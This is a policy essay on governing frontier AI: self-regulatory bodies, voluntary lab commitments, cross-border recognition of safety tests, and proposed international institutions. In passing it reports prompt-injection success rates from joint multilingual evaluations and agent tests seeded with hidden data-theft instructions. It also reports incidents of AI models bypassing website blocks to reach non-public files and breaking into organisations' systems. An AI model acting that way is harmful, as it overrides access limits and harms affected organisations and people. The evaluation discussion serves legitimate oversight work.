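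These advantages don't require self-regulation. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency industry funding, higher salaries and faster procedures. The practical argument for self-regulation is that Congress has never given a direct regulator all three, but has repeatedly used supervised industry bodies for brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

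Critics worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The planned Authority looks vulnerable because its founders would presumably pay for it. If three companies split the budget equally, any one could threaten to withdraw its third after an unwelcome ruling. Thomas would instead fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and nobody could join the board without majority support from both groups.

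That would reduce capture, but it might not satisfy people who distrust such bodies altogether. A Washington Examiner article called FINRA and similar bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state", because they use public power without public accountability. American courts have some sympathy with this view. In *Alpine Securities* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The planned Authority avoids this legal problem only because it would have no public power.

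Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the American fire-safety code for wiring and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust claim. Frontier developers could exclude rivals more subtly. They could require every model to pass a test that takes a large company's computing resources, or declare that only models with secret weights can be safe. The second rule would shut out every open-weight developer, whatever its safety record.

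Antitrust law could also block useful rules. If three competitors agreed to delay any model that failed a test, a court might treat this as a reasonable safety standard or as an agreement to restrict supply. That uncertainty would encourage them to make the standard vague and let each company decide how to respond to a failure. Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety work. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for organising industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Either exemption should cover only safety tests and incident reports, and exclude prices, customers and release dates unrelated to a failed test.

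An industry body seems well suited to designing tests but poorly suited to setting the permitted failure rate, because a strict limit costs its members money.

### Voluntary promises

The White House already has a voluntary agreement on audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, establish internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

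The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will choose their auditors before the planned Authority has certified any, and Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires. One company could hire a team to test for hidden misalignment with full access to its models, another could hire a firm to read its policies, and both would meet the deadline. The companies could make the first round of audits more useful by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the fee, and any other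 business the auditor has with the company.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are even less specific. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that they are meant to set out human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, rather than to prescribe a regulatory system. Under the ten principles, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep them under human control, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles also call for people to share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.

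They therefore cover both alignment and fairness, which the planned Authority's three tasks do not. But fairness here concerns who gains and loses from AI in general, so it would not help an auditor decide whether a hiring tool had treated women unfairly. The "honest by design" principle likewise has no test, permitted failure rate or assessor. Broad wording probably made it easier for competitors to agree, and critics can now quote the principle when a company releases a deceptive model.

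It is also unclear who has promised to follow them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation describes people from those companies and Amazon only as participants who contributed to the principles.

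## Making one country's tests count in another

In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert counted 935 requirements in 84 AI laws and regulations from 19 jurisdictions, an average of 11 per law and 49 per jurisdiction. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) describe Digital Policy Alert in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* as an independent repository of policy changes that links each finding to an official source.

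The total number of requirements reflects how much a developer's lawyers have to read more than how far the laws conflict. Ten countries that each require reports of serious incidents could add ten requirements to the count, although one form might satisfy them all. A single ban on a training method would add only one, but might force a developer to build a separate model. An earlier analysis from Global Trade Alert found that more than half of the requirements it examined concerned either compliance and transparency or design and testing. Shared tests could save developers much duplicated work in both areas.

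### Four degrees of harmonisation

| Degree | What countries share | What each still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions and reporting formats | Tests, assessors and pass marks |
| Shared test methods | How to run and score a test | Who runs it and what result is good enough |
| Mutual recognition of results | Trust in one another's assessors | What to do about the result |
| Identical thresholds | The pass mark | Enforcement |

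Wasi and colleagues propose a "nutrition label" for AI systems. Each system would carry a machine-readable file reporting its energy use, the origin of its training data, and at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups. Each country would set its own legal limits.

Countries can also share a test and keep different pass marks. In a February 2025 exercise run by government AI institutes, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and another 73.7%. Suppose three countries had adopted that test with different pass marks:

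| Pass mark | First model (85.1%) | Second model (73.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | Pass | Fail |
| 90% | Fail | Fail |

When countries share a test but set their own pass marks, someone has to pay for the test only once, and each country still makes its own decision. If they share a pass mark but use different tests, they only appear to agree, because the same model can pass in one country and fail in another. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 would meet a 5% ceiling on cheating with Gray Swan's scenarios but exceed it with peralice's.

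### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, sets requirements for a company's management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI work. The standard contains no test of a model. The company assesses its risks and the effects of its systems, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks the company's documents and practices. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit every year.

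In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had earned such a certificate. Eighteen months later, it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Another country could accept the certificate as evidence about Anthropic's management, but would learn very little about Claude from it.

National standards bodies write these standards through a joint committee of ISO and IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the countries participating in the work, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. These rules help make the standards acceptable in many countries, but they also favour subjects on which governments already agree. For example, a procedure for assessing risk can win such a majority much more easily than a limit on how often a model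 may deceive.

Trade law makes the choice of international standard more important. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule that follows such a standard is also presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The EU lost a case in 2002 because it had reserved the name "sardines" for one species when an international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

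A government that required a deception test could therefore face the objection that it should have relied on ISO/IEC 42001. It could fairly reply that a management standard is an ineffective way to find out whether a model deceives people. The agreement also may not apply, because it covers goods, and a chatbot running on a server in another country looks more like a service. Governments may increasingly put AI tests directly into trade deals. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) predicted that a digital trade agreement among Southeast Asian countries would be the first to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models.

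### Three joint tests

Ten government bodies have tried to develop shared test methods by testing the same models together. They have published three exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models acting as agents |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented facts, languages | Harmful requests and attempts to override instructions | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |
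| Leading institutes | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and UK |

In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and examined how differences in method affected the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, larger exercise, in which the institutes tested the two models in ten languages using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests, another AI model judged the answers, and people from the institutes checked the judgements in their own languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but on privacy they were weaker in English.

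The averages hid some large differences. Japan's institute tried prompt injections, which are inputs designed to override a model's instructions. They succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. If Japan had accepted an English-only result for that model, it would have underestimated the attacks' success rate in Japanese by more than half.

The same test also gave different answers for reasons unrelated to the model's safety:

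- **Law.** One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted poem, but its copyright has expired in Canada.
- **Translation.** A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent.
- **People.** Given similar answers about disabling copyright protection, the French annotator considered the detail usable and the English one did not.
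- **The AI judge.** On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge accepted 359 and the human annotators accepted 319.

Two countries that used the same questions and pass mark could reach opposite verdicts on the same answers if one used an AI judge and the other used human annotators. With a pass mark of 85%, the model would pass with the AI judge's score of 89.8% and fail with the human annotators' score of 79.8%.

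Testing agents proved harder. In the fraud and leakage strand of *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained hidden instructions to steal data, or were so vague that the agent should have asked for clarification first. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%.

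Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the software in some tasks, so these rates don't mean that the agents did harm in more than half of the tasks. A regulator would need separate figures for harm and incompetence. The AI judges were also less reliable than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with people in 15% to 41% of cases depending on the judge and the language. The human annotators disagreed with each other about whether some tasks were malicious, such as one about sending personal data to a doctor.

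Newer agents still do worse outside English. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in ten other languages in *OmnilingualGAIA2* and found scores 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. Larger models did not close the gap. The benchmark measures task completion, so it can't show whether agents are less aligned in those languages, but the gap is a good reason to check.

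### A network without "safety" in its name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its members agreed at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 to change its name and mandate. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

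The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Even full agreement among them would leave out India and China, the two most populous countries, and China is one of the main sources of frontier models.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published by NAAIMES in July 2026, is the network's first shared guidance. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, score every model by the same criteria, and check an AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It allows them to give models different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. This advice would have prevented some of the problems in the joint tests.

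However, the guidance deals mainly with capability tests. It doesn't cover tests of propensity, safeguards or agents, or how to interpret results. Starting with the simplest tests makes sense because many of the intended readers are new evaluators. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next. For now, governments agree much more on how to measure what a model knows or can do than on how to measure whether it behaves well.

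The exercises also give a misleading impression of how many countries can check a model themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found from the published record that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring method. The record does not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some work, and that a country may have chosen its role.

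The AI judges in the agent test disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan institute was well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judge. If Kenya later accepted a result from the same system, it would be relying on a method that works less well for its many Kiswahili speakers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on one another's approvals for decades. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts much of the work that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does on American aircraft, and the FAA does the same for European ones. The two agencies compared their rules first, and they still audit each other's procedures. Joint boards settle disputes, and each side keeps the power to ground an aircraft.

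The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted it the same month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and EASA relied on the FAA, so an error at Boeing passed through both regulators. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

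After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the United States. EASA then insisted on its own review and test flights of the redesign, and asked for further changes. It let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who certify their own company's aircraft. The EU and the United States kept their agreement, but EASA began to examine important new features of American aircraft more closely.

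As with aircraft certification, a regulator could accept a certificate from a foreign government institute that relied on the developer's own tests. Any certificate for a frontier model should therefore specify who ran each test and which results came from the developer. It should also identify the exact version, tools and safeguards tested, because a developer can change a model much faster than a manufacturer can change an aircraft. The country accepting the certificate should keep the power to suspend the model without the issuing country's consent.

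Building such trust can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement only began to work in 2017. American officials had to assess each EU country's inspectors separately, and they finished in 2019. AI institutes are only a few years old, and they have no long record of accidents to learn from and no agreed theory that connects test results to behaviour in use.

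### Australia and South Korea

Australia announced six duties for frontier developers on 10 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), developers would have to:

1. secure their models during development and use;
2. manage serious risks from them;
3. permit independent evaluations;
4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
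6. comply with standards as these change.

The government also proposed a regulator that could impose significant penalties, but has given no amounts and no date for a bill. It announced the six duties, none of which concerns fairness, along with the findings of a review into an OpenAI model that in June had got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. The prime minister said the model had obtained no personal details.

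The duties closely resemble the EU's code and the American state laws, so a developer could reuse most of its paperwork. This is sensible for a country of Australia's size because it gives developers little reason to withdraw. The third duty could be the most valuable, since Australia's institute ran its own tests in the second and third joint exercises and could check doubtful foreign results. The sixth duty does not specify whose standards developers must follow. If Australia adopts standards written elsewhere, it saves money but also accepts other countries' decisions about how much risk is acceptable.

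South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet certain other conditions. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The law separately regulates "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan decisions, where companies must provide human oversight and explain the system's results as far as they can.

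Korea's computation threshold matches the one in California, New York and Illinois, so developers can more easily work out which models the laws cover. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea for officials to deal with. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), too small to make any frontier developer change a release, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's influence depends more on its importance as a market and on the skill of its institute, which designed its own variations of the agent test.

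### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators. Governments could then recognise credible assessments from other countries "where requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

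Microsoft has a commercial interest in both ideas. It sells AI services in most of the world and would save money if one assessment served many markets. It is also a major investor in OpenAI, whose models would go through the same tests. But its proposal is a real concession, because it would make testing compulsory for OpenAI and Microsoft's other suppliers.

People with quite different interests have asked for something similar. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. They assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Many would therefore mainly receive other countries' results and have little ability to check them.

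Microsoft's wording is weak because someone has to decide what counts as "equivalent". If governments must have equivalent requirements before they recognise an assessment, the three countries with pass marks of 70%, 80% and 90% might not qualify, even though they could share the measured result. Governments should therefore recognise each other's evidence but decide for themselves whether to approve a model. This would preserve most of the savings, since running a test usually costs much more than comparing its result with a limit.

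### Blind spots and easy assessors

If one evaluation takes 60 person-days, as in the earlier estimate for the EU's AI Office, ten countries that each run it would need 600 person-days. If they fully recognized each other's results, one country could run it for all ten. But if a single evaluation has a 70% chance of finding a particular fault, relying on one would leave a 30% chance that all ten countries miss it.

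Three independent evaluations would take 180 person-days and reduce that chance to 0.3^3, or 2.7%. As with Anthropic's lines of evidence, this works only if the evaluations don't share a blind spot, so they need different scenarios and different AI judges. When Japan and Australia reran parts of the second joint test, they kept the same questions and nearly the same settings. That was a useful check of repeatability but was unlikely to reveal anything the questions had missed.

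Recognition can also let developers shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose ten institutes can each clear a model for the whole group, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a particular dangerous model. If the developer tries all ten and their errors are independent, its chance of getting at least one clearance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Europe has had this problem with medical devices. A certificate from one notified body was valid throughout the EU, and manufacturers chose which body to use. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a notified body prepared to approve it. The EU has since tightened its rules on these bodies. For AI, the group of countries could assign assessors at random and repeat some of their work, as in the Gujarat trial. It could also tell every member about failed attempts at certification.

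Some results would be easier to share than others. Breaking into a network takes much the same skill in every country, so one good test of hacking ability could serve many of them. A test of what a model refuses has to be rerun in each major language and checked against local law. Fairness audits are the hardest to share, because countries differ in which groups matter and in their rules on collecting data about them. France, for instance, sharply restricts data on race and ethnicity, so its regulator would find it difficult to repeat a New York hiring audit on French applicants. The regulator could still give a model pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, since that requires no data about real people.

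## Proposals for an international body with power over frontier models

Countries that recognise one another's tests still decide individually how to act on the results, and a government that doesn't want its developers tested can stay out. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a stronger arrangement.

Their statement appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes a request of each of three groups:

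- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

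The third request is the most ambitious but also the most cautiously worded. The signatories asked governments only to explore the idea, and specified a meeting as the one response when a model crosses a threshold. They did not propose giving the institution power to stop a training run or a release.

The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The American and Chinese absences matter most because most frontier developers are from those two countries. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI as the signatories issued their call.

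### A board, an inspectorate or a certificate

The main proposals differ in how they would get countries to comply:

| Design | What it would check | Why a country would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | Probably national rules and regulators | Peer pressure |
| Inspectorate for AI | Large training runs and data centres | Access to advanced chips |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Whether a government supervises its developers properly | Access to members' markets, and possibly to chips |

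Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). The idea seems to date from the G7 summit in June. The Logic, citing an OpenAI executive, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set standards together, and that Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

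The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to agree on policies, which they write into their own national rules, and they publish reviews of one another's progress. The FSB publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national supervisors hold those banks to stricter rules. A similar board for AI could list frontier developers, agree on minimum tests and review each member's regulator.

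Governments could quickly set up a technology board modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), because it would not need a treaty. But the FSB's members supervise nearly all of the world's largest banks, while the members of a technology board without the United States and China would supervise few of the developers on its list.

The second design copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system might grow out of national rules:

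1. Governments require developers to report large training runs in advance, and later to submit risk assessments or get approval.
2. Large data centres give auditors anonymised reports of how companies use their chips.
3. An international agency monitors whether national systems meet common standards, and eventually tries out inspections of data centres.
4. Only countries with a certified system may import advanced chips.

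An auditor could check the usage reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. Suppose a hidden run uses 5% of the chips in a data centre, and every chip in the run answers late. If the auditor tests 100 chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

An auditor has no chance of detecting a training run in a data centre it doesn't know about. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where it regularly inspected declared sites but uncovered a secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Belfield thinks frontier training would be harder to hide, because a run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and because only one to three companies in the world can perform many of the steps in making advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling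 if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

Even with a perfect count of chips, the agency could learn only that a developer had trained a model, not whether the model deceives people. It would still need tests of how models tend to behave, and governments have made little progress on those.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the third design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

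### A developer in a country that hasn't joined

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $5 billion a year, 40% of it from customers in member countries, but its own government has not joined. The developer tests its models carefully, but it can't apply for a certificate because the organisation certifies only jurisdictions. When the members' ban takes effect, it loses $2 billion of that profit each year.

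The developer now has a good reason to lobby its government to join. If joining meant tests and delays that cost it $500 million a year, it would still be $1.5 billion better off. It could also move its research and headquarters to a member country. Either way, a member country's regulator or a certified one would supervise it, and no foreign inspector would have to enter the country by force.

The pressure depends on the size of the members' market. If joining still cost $500 million, a developer that made less than 10% of its profit in member countries would be better off losing those markets. The members also have to stay united. If one member accounted for three-quarters of the developer's $2 billion and lifted the ban, the developer would lose only $500 million, no more than the cost of joining. That member would be strongly tempted to lift the ban if the banned model were better than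 its own companies' alternatives.

A ban on imports made with AI would be very hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell which model was used to design a car or write its software, so members would have to rely on companies' records. A ban limited to direct sales of AI services would be more practical, but a company could use the banned model abroad and export the results.

Some cases would escape almost completely:

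- **Open weights.** If the developer publishes its model's weights, people in member countries can download them without buying anything. Members could forbid large companies and cloud services to use the model, but that would do little to stop a criminal with a copy.
- **Internal use.** A developer might never sell its most dangerous model. The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental, and a ban on sales would not have prevented it.
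- **A large home market.** A Chinese developer with hundreds of millions of domestic users might accept the loss of foreign sales. The United States could also retaliate, because many members depend on American models.

The American threat is realistic, because Washington could deny advanced American models to countries that joined an organisation it disliked. The June export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to such models (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

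Certification looks most useful against a medium-sized country that hopes to attract developers with weak rules, because developers there would need foreign customers and would lose them without certification. Certification would probably not force the United States or China to accept outside standards.

### What bankers and airlines do

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets them for civil aviation. These older systems bind governments in different ways.

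| | Basel Committee | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreement among supervisors | A treaty signed in 1944 |
| Members | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | 193 countries |
| How it checks | Reviews members' banking rules and publishes grades | Audits national aviation regulators |
| What follows a failure | Bad publicity and possible pressure from foreign supervisors | A public warning, after which other countries may restrict the country's airlines |

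In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The agreement had no legal force, but almost every country with international banks adopted it. An important reason was that the United States and Britain, home to the two main financial centres, had announced a joint standard in 1987 and might have applied it to foreign banks. A technology board would need similar backing from countries where developers need to do business.

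From 2004, the Basel Committee's rules allowed large banks to estimate their own risks, a weakness shared by the EU's code of practice for AI, which lets developers define their own risk tiers. In 2013 the committee compared how banks assessed the same borrowers and found that, for the most extreme banks, differences in method could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. It later set a floor, so that a bank's own model could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. An AI body could likewise let developers design their own tests but require every model to take at least one common test.

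The Basel Committee's grades for banking rules have also had limited effect on powerful members. In 2014 the committee rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", its second-worst grade, and the EU faced no penalty.

ICAO comes closer to certifying jurisdictions, because its auditors check whether a government can supervise its airlines, rather than inspecting every aircraft. In 2015 they found serious weaknesses in Thailand's system for certifying airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reassessed its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

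Countries could enforce aviation standards because airlines need permission to land. Each country could restrict landings at its own airports, and travellers could usually choose another airline. Countries would find it much harder to block an AI model that anyone can copy, or to give up the best model on the market. ICAO's audits are also only as good as the national regulators they rely on, and even the US regulator, one of the most experienced in the world, approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a dangerous design flaw.

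### What states could agree on

Many people expect countries to agree more easily on limits to dangerous conduct than on fairness, and there is good evidence for this. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, included fairness and bias mitigation among many matters that governments needed to address. But Computer Weekly reported that the signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The September 2026 statement doesn't mention bias or discrimination at all.

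The EU, the United States, China and Kenya would all object if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without anyone's instruction, but they would not agree about a hiring tool that marks applicants down for career breaks. EU law would require the employer to justify the penalty, the US federal government opposes liability for unequal results, and China's test might not detect the problem.

Governments could agree on a narrow fairness standard. The EU, the United States and China all have laws against deliberately rejecting someone for a job because of their sex or ethnicity. Their regulators could share a test of whether a model judges a job application differently when only the applicant's name changes, and leave the rules on unequal outcomes to national law.

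Governments would probably accept a rule only against unauthorised cyberattacks, because their intelligence services may want models that can break into foreign networks. They would also agree to a ban much more easily than to inspections. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 but still has no inspectorate. The United States rejected a draft verification system in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its companies and defence programmes. Frontier developers and their governments would raise the same objection.

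Fairness standards are easier to verify from outside a company. A regulator in Nairobi can test a public chatbot for discrimination without anyone's permission, but it can't check a model that a company in California uses only internally. An international body may therefore have the most trouble verifying the rules that are easiest to agree on.

Countries also disagree about how to set thresholds. In May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. More than two years later, the September signatories were still asking for common standards. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including experts and politicians, called for an international agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026 (MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders,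 politicians, laureates* (2025)). That deadline is now very close.

For many developing countries, fairness mainly means access to the technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system that gives all countries a voice and a share of the benefits. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would probably see a scheme that offered chips only to certified countries as another such control.

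An international AI agreement could follow the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield similarly wants an AI agency to promote research and share benefits as well as monitor compliance. A country such as Kenya might benefit more from help with running its own tests than from taking part in a meeting about thresholds.

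The most realistic starting point is a shared system for reporting incidents. It requires no agreement on fairness or acceptable risk, and a country that has just been attacked by a foreign company's AI agents needs the information quickly. Governments could then add rules against unauthorised attacks and models evading human control, since those are the incidents they would be reporting.

### Where diplomacy stands

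The leaders of nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November 2026. They included France, Japan and the UK, three of the countries missing in September, but not the United States, China or India. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and six other companies also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

The declaration's signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, along with a public repository of test methods and results. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use, which an import ban would not cover. The signatories also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but set no specific rule.

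The declaration creates no international institution either. The signatories agreed to consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. They also listed verification among their urgent priorities, although that word is missing from the same passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. That is fair, since a signatory that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The promise to publish results in a common format could still be useful, because outsiders can easily see whether governments have kept it.

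The UK hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement there. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States, China and India all belong to it, and it has already created the Financial Stability Board. But it works by consensus, so any member could block a strong agreement.

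The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress will make a deal more likely. That seems optimistic for a treaty, because President Trump controls American diplomacy until January 2029 and a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could more easily pass domestic testing rules that other countries could then recognise.

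American companies are more interested in cooperation than their government is. At the June summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead any international effort. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of common standards, but give governments and civil society a role and make the standards enforceable. Those conditions would be essential because an international body that only repeated the industry's own standards would add little.

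The UN has the widest membership but little power over developers. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a government. The Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September, can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If Western governments built their own board while China built this organisation, developers might face two sets of international standards.

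Canada is still trying to get its board started. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that governments needed to set up a global safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders have asked those leaders to support the board. With the EU, Japan and the UK as members, it could begin by collecting incident reports and reviewing national regulators, and leave places open for the US and China.
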